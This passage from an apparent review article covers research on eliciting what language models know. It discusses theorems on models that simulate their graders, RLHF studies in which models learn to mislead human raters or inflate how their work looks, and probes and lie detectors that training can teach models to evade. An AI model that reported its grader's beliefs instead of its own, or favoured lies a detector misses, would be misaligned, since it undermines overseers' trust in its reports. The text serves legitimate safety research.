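People could also compare the reporter's answers across similar cases. A reporter that mentions tampering only when the tampering is visible is probably a simulator. But a simulator might learn to give consistent answers, and in some situations this could be easier than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this last argument has gaps.

Most of these arguments rest on the assumption that people make no mistakes in the training answers. An appendix on such mistakes repeats the earlier suggestion that an answer should lose points only when a person is confident that another is better. It adds that an AI critic could point out how the person might be wrong, so that people withhold judgment more often.

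The error rate that training can tolerate depends partly on how many examples the model needs to learn the translator. If it needs 10,000, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is clearly tolerable. The automated fact-checkers described earlier are nowhere near that accurate.

In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method could solve the problem even in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still starts from the task of telling a safe diamond from one that only appears safe.

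### Two theorems about graders

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the informal argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The trainers have the same reports, so they can score its answers about rainfall. Nobody has measured sunshine, so they can't score its answers about that against the truth, even though the AI may be able to infer sunshine from the other measurements.

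Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if the AI considers it the most probable one. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer its grader considers most probable. Evaluation simulators include the human simulator and models that imitate a program or another AI.

Let *Y* be the true answer to a question, *E* the answer the grader believes, and *x* everything the AI observes. The AI earns 1 point if its answer matches *E* and 0 otherwise. It maximizes its average score by choosing the answer the grader is most likely to believe, which is the *y* with the highest P(*E* = *y* | *x*). The honest choice is the answer most likely to be true, which is the *y* with the highest P(*Y* = *y* | *x*). If these two answers differ for some question in training, the grader makes what Friedl and colleagues call a learnable mistake.

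An AI that always maximizes its reward will then report the grader's belief instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues prove this for every AI that is "robustly capable", meaning that it acts optimally under any change in its environment. To show that such an AI knows better than its grader, they use an earlier result that an agent can act optimally under enough different conditions only if it has learned an accurate model of its environment.

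Random errors, like those in the programming experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, don't necessarily have this effect, because the true answer can still be the one the grader is most likely to accept.

Even perfect grading during training does not guarantee an honest model. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and gets every label right in training but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. A model that predicts the true label and one that predicts the engineer's label (an "evaluation simulator") both get full marks in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may produce the evaluation simulator. They attach no probability to this outcome, so the theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely.

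The proof is short, and its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. If training can return any agent with full marks, and one of those agents is a simulator, then training can return a simulator. The theorem is mainly useful for narrowing down where a solution could come from. More or better-chosen training questions can help only if they include some that the simulator would get wrong and to which the grader knows the true answer. Otherwise, something other than the scores has to favour honesty, such as a penalty on complexity or a method that reads the model's internal activity. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others that score equally well, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they favour honest models.

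The other assumptions also limit what the theorems imply about chatbots:

- Real models are not optimal. One KnowRL run kept answering questions although refusing all of them would have earned far more.
- The AI and its trainers have to share the same concepts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If someone asks this AI whether there was miasma at a party, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.
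- For the theorem about learnable mistakes, an answer may affect nothing except the reward. A chatbot's answer also affects what the user does next.
- The AI has to name a value. "I don't know" is not one of the possible answers.

### What a strict grader would teach

The last of these assumptions matters most for unresolved claims. Suppose a trainer asks a model whether Wardere has published a memoir. The grader searches its sources and marks "yes" correct if it finds the book and "no" correct if it doesn't. The model is 99% sure that the book exists, and the grader confirms 30% of true claims like this one. The chance that the grader will mark "yes" correct is 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.3. The model is therefore more likely to be marked correct if it answers "no", even though it believes the book exists, so this is a learnable mistake.

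With such a grader, the mistake arises whenever the model's confidence *p* is above one half and *pv* is below one half. If *v* is 0.68, as in the rough estimate for VeriScore, the grader will probably confirm a claim that is certainly true, so honesty still scores best. But this holds only if the model can't tell which true claims the grader will miss. If it learns which subjects the grader covers badly, such as village schools, it can predict the grader's errors on them. Learning more about these gaps therefore gives the model more chances to score well by answering dishonestly.

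The theorem predicts that the model will agree with the grader and say that Wardere has published no memoir, rather than stay silent. This false denial is worse for a reader than "I don't know", because it gives them a reason to stop looking.

Friedl and colleagues leave out abstention, but it is easy to add. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The best answer then depends on what the grader does when it finds no evidence either way. The table gives the average scores for the memoir question, assuming the grader never finds evidence for a book that doesn't exist. In the last two rows, if there is no book, the grader finds evidence that it doesn't exist 30% of the time.

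| What the grader does when it finds nothing | "She has published a memoir" | "She has not" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the answer "no" | −0.41 | +0.41 | 0 |
| Rejects both answers | −0.41 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Scores both answers as zero | +0.29 | −0.29 | 0 |

If the grader treats missing evidence as a "no", the option to abstain does not help at this penalty, because a denial still earns more than abstaining. With a penalty of 3, the denial earns −0.19 on average, so abstaining becomes the best choice. A larger penalty would therefore lead the model to falsely say "I don't know" instead of giving a false denial.

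A grader like FActScore's would probably reject both answers, since Wikipedia rarely states that someone has not written a book. If the model had to answer, the truth would still score better than the denial. The model gains from hiding the book only because it can abstain. This may partly explain why the experiments with faulty graders, which did not let models abstain, showed so little lasting damage.

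Scoring unresolved answers as zero makes the honest answer the best one, which removes the learnable mistake as long as the grader's remaining verdicts are right. It still doesn't guarantee honesty, because the theorem about perfect grading now applies. On every question the grader can settle, the model gets the same score for answering honestly as for simulating the grader, and it might do either on the rest. So a neutral score doesn't rule out misreporting, but unlike a strict penalty, it gives an ideal model no reason to misreport its beliefs.

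*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to deal with systematic errors. During training, the model receives a description of its grader and learns to fit its response to that description. In deployment, it receives a description of an ideal grader. For example, a developer might tell the model in training that the grader accepts only what Wikipedia confirms, and later ask for answers that would satisfy a grader who knows everything. The model could then learn to leave out the memoir for the first grader rather than in every case. But no ideal grader exists to score the model in training. When the model reads the new description, it might give its own beliefs or what people would expect an ideal grader to believe, and scores from real graders may not distinguish the two.

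### Raters who see only part of the work

A grader with incomplete evidence can also push a model to do more than it should. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback when the raters see only part of what the AI did. A rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers the work that seems better under that belief, so ordinary training rewards work for how good it looks to the rater.

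For any piece of work, let *G* be its true value and let *G*ₒ be the value a rater would expect from what they can see. The rater overestimates the work if *G*ₒ is larger than *G* and underestimates it if *G*ₒ is smaller. Lang and colleagues compare the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that is truly best, and define two kinds of failure:

- In deceptive inflation, the average overestimate grows and the work looks better to the rater.
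- In overjustification, the average underestimate shrinks, but the true value of the work falls.

They prove that if the best-looking behaviour and the truly best behaviour differ, an AI trained to look good must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI has to install the software package NumPy, and the rater sees only a log. With the normal settings, the log shows no message whether the AI successfully installs NumPy or skips the installation. The AI can also print a long log that proves it succeeded, but the user would prefer not to see one, so the best choice is to install NumPy with the normal settings. Lang and colleagues simulated two raters. When the first saw no message, it was 90% sure that the AI had installed NumPy, and training with this rater taught the AI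 to skip the installation. The second was only 10% sure, and training with it taught the AI to print the long log.

The trusting rater resembles a grader that gives credit for claims it hasn't checked, and the sceptical rater resembles one that counts unresolved claims as wrong. Scepticism is safer here because the AI at least installs the package, but it can have substantial drawbacks. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on the details, the adviser is better informed but they have no time left to plan.

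A chatbot might overjustify by filling its answers with quotations and citations, or by choosing facts that are easy to source over facts that answer the question. Some of this sourcing is useful, since readers also want to check what they read. The problem is worse when no citation can support a claim, because the model then has no equivalent of the long log.

The definition of overjustification also fits a model that drops such a claim. With a penalty of 1, a perfect grader would give the claim about Wardere's memoir 0.98 points on average, but the strict grader gives it −0.41, an underestimate of 1.39. If the model says nothing, the true value and the score are both zero, so the underestimate disappears, but the value of the claim is lost too. In this theory, the same sceptical rater can lead a model to give too much proof or to leave claims out, depending on whether proof is available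 and how much value is lost by providing it.

Lang and colleagues also tried training software that accounts for the rater's limited view. Given an accurate account of how the rater interprets a missing message, the software can infer what the rater values and train the AI on that. In four simulations where ordinary training had failed, this produced the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. They attribute the remaining failure to ambiguity. When two outcomes look the same to a rater, the rater's choices can't always reveal what each is worth.

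The remedy also requires the software to have information about what raters believe, which can differ from person to person. For fact-checking, it would need a good estimate of *v* for each kind of claim. With those estimates, a developer could raise the score for an unconfirmed claim about a village school while keeping it low for one about a head of state. But nobody can estimate *v* for claims that are currently uncheckable.

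### An experiment with human raters and its flaws

Later researchers found serious errors in the best-known experiment on whether training makes models better at fooling people, which had seemed to support the theory. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another of the same size to write programs. A reward model that imitated human judgments scored the answers. The programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

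They then paid people to judge answers from before and after training. The raters had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On programming, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues found that the reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model to write code that was harder to read.

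Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results. They found that during training the software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the two versions, it judged that the shortened text was no longer enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not see the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. In the repeated runs, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

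Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues replied that the published paper doesn't mention this choice, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other help deciding whether an argument was correct.

They then repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, so the model no longer became less accurate as it earned more reward. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on other details of the setup.

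The correction has limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one setting, did not repeat the tests with human raters, and did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They object that the experiment by Wen and colleagues reveals little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

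The original experiment is also weak evidence about hidden knowledge, because a model that has read a tenth of a story usually doesn't know the answer and so has little to hide. The corrected run is more encouraging. Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, so that one could answer and the other could check, and training made the model more accurate. But testing whether a model would report its own beliefs or its grader's requires giving the full story to the model and withholding it from the grader, and neither experiment did this.

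## Does unspoken knowledge stay in the model, and can it be brought out?

A model that no longer states a true claim may still contain that knowledge, which an overseer could then try to recover. Researchers have several methods for detecting such knowledge, and they have tried training models to give answers that no grader can check. Few of the models they studied had been trained with a penalty for unresolved claims, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effects of that penalty. They concern how much models leave unsaid for other reasons and how well the recovery methods work.

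### Telling silence from loss

The simplest test is to force the model to answer. When Che and colleagues did this with questions their model had learned to refuse, it was nearly always right. The test is less informative if a model already answers but gives the answer its grader expects.

Another test is to ask the same question many times and see whether the right answer ever appears. This test can miss knowledge that is still in the model. In the runs by Che and colleagues, the median chance of answering a known question fell to 0.00002 or less. At that rate, a thousand attempts would all be refusals about 98% of the time.

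*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) prompts a model to reproduce a fact in its original context. If the model can do that but can't answer a question about the fact, it has stored the fact and fails to recall it. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, which turns the activity at one layer into a score, such as how likely a statement is to be true. They fit the probe on statements with known answers and test it on others. If it succeeds, the activity contains information about truth, although the model may not use that information when it answers.

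In an early test of this idea in 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise, so the experimenters knew that these errors did not come from ignorance. Probes could usually still read the right answer from the model's internal activity. But the experimenters had created this concealment on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how much knowledge ordinary models leave out of their answers.

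### What ordinary models leave unsaid

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured unspoken knowledge in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label an artist recorded for. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it was missing. They then compared several ways of scoring the answers.

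Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. For example, they asked Google's Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. They scored two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. When they scored each answer by the probability that Gemma would write it, the right answer scored higher in three pairs. When they asked Gemma whether each answer was correct and used the probability that it would reply "True", the right answer scored higher in five. With a probe on Gemma's internal activity, it scored higher in all eight.

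On average across the three models, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, and Gekhman and colleagues do not know why the models differ so much.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required the model to give the right answer a very low probability. Someone relying only on repeated sampling would have concluded that the model had lost these answers or never learned them.

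An overseer could not easily use this knowledge, though. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the list whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Most of the gain therefore depended on someone supplying right answers that the models could recognize but almost never produce. For a claim that nobody can check, an overseer would not have the right answer to add.

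These results also show that a model can have a large gap between what it represents and what it says without being trained with a strict grader. Finding a gap after such training therefore does not show that the training caused it, so experiments on suppression would have to measure the gap before and after.

### When the answer is only off by a threshold

Some knowledge that seems hidden is much easier to bring out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and a small change made the other half invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so exactly half its answers were right.

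A probe trained on problems with a different logical structure could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Given one of each at random, it scored the valid one higher 96% of the time (an AUROC of 0.96), compared with 50% by chance. But the model's own output did almost as well. Villuri and colleagues measured how much more strongly the model leaned towards "yes" than "no", and this margin ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time. The margin was lower for invalid conclusions, but never low enough for the model to answer "no".

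Adjusting the threshold, a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the margin ranked conclusions correctly 98.0% of the time and the probe 98.9%, so the probe added hardly anything to what the margin already showed.

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three cases:

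- The answer is miscalibrated if the output ranks true and false claims well but the threshold is in the wrong place. A correction to the output is enough to recover it.
- The answer is concealed if a probe can find it but the output does not reflect it. Recovering it requires access to the model's internal activity.
- The answer is absent if neither the output nor a probe shows it.

To check that comparing a model's output with a probe would not always suggest hidden knowledge, the researchers asked models where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. Every wrong answer was the correct endpoint of another path, so the wording could not reveal which answers were wrong. On paths too long for the model to follow, the output ranked answers correctly 54% of the time and the probe 58%. On short paths, the figures were 59% and 70%.

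Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier research called hidden knowledge is already in the model's output. Their evidence is good for yes-or-no logic questions but weaker for recalled facts. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with scores based on output probabilities, and the probe still did better. However, Villuri and colleagues found that when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as a probe can. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare their probe with the wording of the answers, so surface cues could account for part of the probe's advantage. Their design limits this risk because the probe has to choose between answers to the same question.

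Whether suppressed knowledge can be brought out depends largely on which of the three cases a strict grader would produce. A model that has become generally reluctant to make claims may be merely miscalibrated. The models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained into bluffing look similar, since a probe still ranked their problems correctly but its scores had shifted. An overseer might undo such a change with a few examples or a new threshold. A model that had learned to predict its grader's verdicts would be harder to correct. When asked about books that Wikipedia leaves out, it would answer according to Wikipedia's coverage rather than whether the books exist, so no threshold on those answers would separate the real books from the invented ones.

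### Training without a grader for the hard cases

Two families of methods try to elicit a model's beliefs about hard claims without grading those claims, so neither penalizes the model for claims a grader can't confirm. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model or probe on cases people can check, in the hope that it will also be right about cases they can't. Unsupervised elicitation uses no known correct answers. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, assuming that the labels most coherent according to the model match its beliefs.

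Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a well-known unsupervised method. It fits a probe in four steps:

1. Write each claim as a question with both possible answers, such as "Has Hibo Wardere published a memoir? Yes" and "Has Hibo Wardere published a memoir? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its internal activity at the last word. From each "Yes" recording, subtract the average of all the "Yes" recordings, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
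3. Fit a probe that turns each recording into a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is the number for "Yes" and *b* the number for "No", choose the probe that makes (*a* − (1 − *b*))² + min(*a*, *b*)² as small as possible on average.
4. Score each claim by how far its "Yes" reading exceeds its "No" reading.

The first term in step 3 requires consistency. If "Yes" has a 95% chance of being right, "No" should have 5%. The second term requires confidence, because a probe could otherwise give 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent. The penalty for readings of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.25, a hundred times the penalty of 0.0025 for readings of 0.95 and 0.05.

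The formula fits any property that one version of a claim has and the other lacks, which could be truth or whether a particular person would agree with the claim. Swapping "true" and "false" also leaves the result unchanged, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

### Three tests of these methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests made both kinds of method look better than they are. The test data had no feature more prominent than truth, contained equal numbers of true and false examples, and included only questions the model could answer. Canavan and colleagues built data without each of these advantages and used Llama models that had only been pretrained on text.

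For the first test, Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation had a smaller effect, within 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense had almost none. They suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model.

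The results were worse with naturally occurring features. When the task was to classify politicians' statements as factually correct or not, every method except one that combined many probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Contrast-consistent search and similar methods could fail in the same way on unresolved claims. If the most prominent yes-or-no property of a claim is whether people believe it, the probe may detect that instead of truth, and it would then behave like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues warned about.

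The second test used unequal numbers of true and false examples. This matters for unresolved claims because an overseer does not know what share of them is true, and training can change that share. On mathematics, contrast-consistent search worked well when every solution in its training data was wrong, but did significantly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues also used the methods to separate harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

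In the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. The share approaches 100% if the opinions all get similar scores near the middle, and it is 50% if a method treats both kinds alike. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. In a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they report that one method, which repeatedly feeds the model its own labels as examples, ended up classifying all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

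This failure matters most for unresolved claims, which mix things the model knows with things it has made up. Suppose there are 1,000 such claims. The model knows 500 to be true and has no idea about the other 500, half of which are true. A readout that gives a definite verdict on every claim might label 750 true, made up of the 500 known claims and half of the guesses, and 625 of the 750 would be true. If the model knew only 100 of the 1,000, the same readout would label 550 claims true, and 325 of them would be true. An overseer who can't check the claims sees a confident list in both cases and can't tell whether it is 83% or 59% accurate. A readout that also showed the model's uncertainty would let the overseer keep the known claims and set the guesses aside.

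Political opinions are an imperfect stand-in for factual questions a model can't answer, because the model may treat questions of values differently. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing such different material is unrealistic, and some methods did badly because they learned to tell mathematics from politics. Still, the formula for contrast-consistent search explicitly penalizes intermediate readings, so one would expect the method to be overconfident on unanswerable questions.

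Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining many probes and adding training on easy labelled cases to an unsupervised method. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. Their results may slightly overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used the right answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". An overseer wouldn't have those answers for uncheckable claims.

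### Describing the grader to the model

Two small experiments have tested the idea behind *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, which is to describe a flawed grader during training and an ideal one in deployment. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on politically slanted articles, with prompts that named each article's slant, such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". At deployment, the prompt asked for "unbiased" writing, a label the model had never seen in this training. An AI judge scored its articles 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Labels assigned at random gave no improvement.

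However, the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness that the slanted articles would otherwise have caused. Anthropic's models wrote the training articles and judged the results, which may have biased the results in the method's favour.

The second test is closer to honesty about facts. A Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing with the user earned *s* points, where *s* represented how easily the grader was swayed. During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described it. At deployment, the prompt described a grader who could not be swayed. The model then accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine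 training runs, six of which learned to follow the description and three of which did not.

This success is weaker evidence than it may seem. In half of the range used for training, *s* was below 1, so rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than agreeing with it. The model had therefore received higher rewards for honesty under the stricter descriptions, and at deployment it had to go further in the same direction. For uncheckable claims, the method would have to extend a pattern from claims where better graders give better rewards to claims where no grader does.

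### Lie detectors as a guide for labelling

Probes can also help graders during training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies one such method. Researchers first train a probe to detect lies, using a small set of replies known to be honest or deceptive. A trusted but expensive reviewer then judges any remaining replies the probe flags, and a cheap reviewer who can be fooled judges the rest. Researchers train the model on these judgments.

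The data set, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 pairs of replies. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, one reply admits the problem and the other denies it. Cundy and Gleave assumed that the cheap reviewer prefers the lie, so they gave an undetected lie 2 points, an honest reply 1 and a detected lie −1.

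If the detector catches a share *t* of the lies, lying earns an average of 2(1 − *t*) − *t* points, or 2 − 3*t*. This is less than the 1 point for honesty when *t* is above one third. The experiments required much better detectors. With a common form of reinforcement learning, detectors that caught less than about 70% of the lies left models that deceived in more than 85% of their replies, mostly undetected. The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught, but training can lead a model to favour lies that are less likely to be caught.

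Models became honest when the detector caught most lies, or when training kept them close enough to an honest original model. Training on replies written in advance, rather than on the model's own attempts, was also safer and kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies and a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

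A year later, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the method on models with up to 405 billion parameters. When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the largest. This trend is encouraging if it holds elsewhere, because larger models are more likely to contain knowledge their graders lack.

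The detector's weakness is that it flags honest replies too often. The table below shows the share of honest DolusChat replies that detectors flagged when set to catch 90% of lies.

| Data used to train the detector | Honest replies flagged, Llama 70B | Honest replies flagged, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat itself | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 43% |

Only the lower two rows are relevant for uncheckable claims, because nobody can label such claims as honest or deceptive, so the detector has to learn from other material. If a trusted reviewer examines every flagged reply, the false alarms cost money. They would do more damage in the cheaper version Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, which gives flagged replies a negative reward without reviewing them. On DolusChat, that version worked almost as well as the original because its detector rarely flagged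 honest replies. But with the transferred Qwen detectors, training would punish about half of all honest replies. The detector would then resemble the strict fact-checkers, with a confirmation rate of 0.33 to 0.57.

DolusChat is also an easy case because every lie in it contradicts something in the prompt. A monitor that only reads the conversation can therefore find the lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such monitors to do better than probes here. A denial that Wardere wrote a memoir would not contradict anything in the prompt. Tests in which only the model's internal activity reveals the lie would better show how useful the method is for hidden knowledge.

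### Turning internal activity into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words, which could reveal information that researchers didn't think to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of a recording of the model's activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the recording from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so a description that leaves out important information scores badly.

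Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the tool to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Other methods supported the finding. This is a kind of unspoken knowledge, though it concerns the model's circumstances rather than a fact about the world. The tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The descriptions became more informative during training, but one could in principle help the reconstruction and still mislead a human reader.

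Other tools read out individual concepts at intermediate stages of the model's processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool that discards sources of poor readings and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They present the work as preliminary.

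Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

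### How to check the readout

If such a tool indicates that a model believes a claim its grader could not confirm, the overseer has to decide whether to trust the reading. Researchers normally test readings against cases where they know what the tool should show. Gekhman and colleagues had a database of right answers, and Canavan and colleagues had worked solutions. When a tool suggests that a model has recognized a test, researchers can change the prompt to look less like a test and see whether the reading changes.

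None of this works directly for an uncheckable claim. The overseer can't compare the readout with the facts, and comparing it with the model's answer doesn't help when that answer is in doubt. Agreement between several readouts is better evidence, but only if they don't share an error. Two probes that both track what people tend to believe would agree on a popular mistake. Good results on checkable claims don't settle the matter either, because a model that simulates its grader can do just as well on them. Friedl and colleagues proved this for graders' scores.

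Even an accurate readout would show only what the model believes. If the model had absorbed a false rumour about Wardere's memoir, the readout would show that the model believed it. The overseer would need separate evidence of how often the model is right about claims of that kind, and has no such evidence for claims that nobody has ever checked.

Experimenters can partly address this by withholding facts they know. They could train a model with a grader that lacks access to certain sources, fit the readout without those sources, and then check the readout's reports against them. This would test the readout on claims the grader couldn't check and show whether suppressed knowledge can be recovered. For claims that no one can check, the overseer would still have to assume that the readout works as well as it did in the test. Canavan and colleagues warn that if this assumption is wrong, the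 failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

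## How could a grader score claims it cannot check?

Tools that read a model's internal activity might recover knowledge that training has suppressed, but a better scoring rule might prevent the suppression. Such a rule should avoid penalizing true claims that the grader can't confirm, without rewarding made-up ones. Counting unresolved claims as wrong penalizes true but obscure claims, while scoring them as zero can encourage a model to make up details that no source contradicts. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, but they have mostly tested them on questions whose answers could be checked or on tasks other than stating facts, so the evidence on how well they handle uncheckable claims is indirect.

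### Penalizing only contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models with a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They stored up to ten web pages for each training question. When the model answers, a program picks the eight most relevant passages, and a second model, the grader, compares the whole answer with them. The answer earns 1 point if nothing in it contradicts the passages and 0 otherwise. The grader has instructions to award the point even if the answer contains information that isn't in the passages.

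Confirmed claims earn nothing under this rule, so adding a claim can only lower the expected reward, by the chance that the grader refutes it. Suppose again that the grader refutes 30% of false claims about an obscure subject. A claim that is 99% likely to be true then has a 0.3% chance of being refuted. An invented claim that is 80% likely to be false, of a kind the grader refutes only 5% of the time when false, has a 4% chance. A claim about a famous subject that is 40% likely to be false, and that the grader would refute 95% of the time if it were, has a 38% chance. The rule therefore barely discourages a model from stating obscure facts it knows, and inventing claims no longer raises the reward, although the penalty for doing so is small.

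In biographies by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the hallucination rate fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. This rate is the share of claims that a separate test grader could not support. The average rate for biographies and a second set of long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. A typical biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of supported claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The model dropped about 16 unsupported claims per biography, although the reward never penalized a claim just for lacking support. It may have learned to guess less in general, because it couldn't predict which guesses the passages would contradict. It is unclear whether it also dropped true claims that nobody could confirm. The test grader counted only supported claims as correct, so removing a mention of a real but undocumented memoir would have looked like an improvement.

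Chen and colleagues also discarded training questions with fewer than three web pages, because so little evidence often can't support a reliable check. They therefore did not test the reward on questions where no claim can be checked. Every answer to such a question would earn the point, so the reward would not discourage a model from stating what it knows or from making things up.

This rule never penalizes an empty answer. The anchor to the model's original version is what keeps it answering. When Chen and colleagues set the anchor to a third of the strength that worked, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The anchor may be fragile, since Che and colleagues found that it loses its effect once a model has nearly stopped answering.

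On short questions, "I don't know" earns the same point as a right answer. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about more and less famous subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues made the trained model answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. The model had therefore kept its knowledge and, allowing for lucky guesses, withheld only a little of it.

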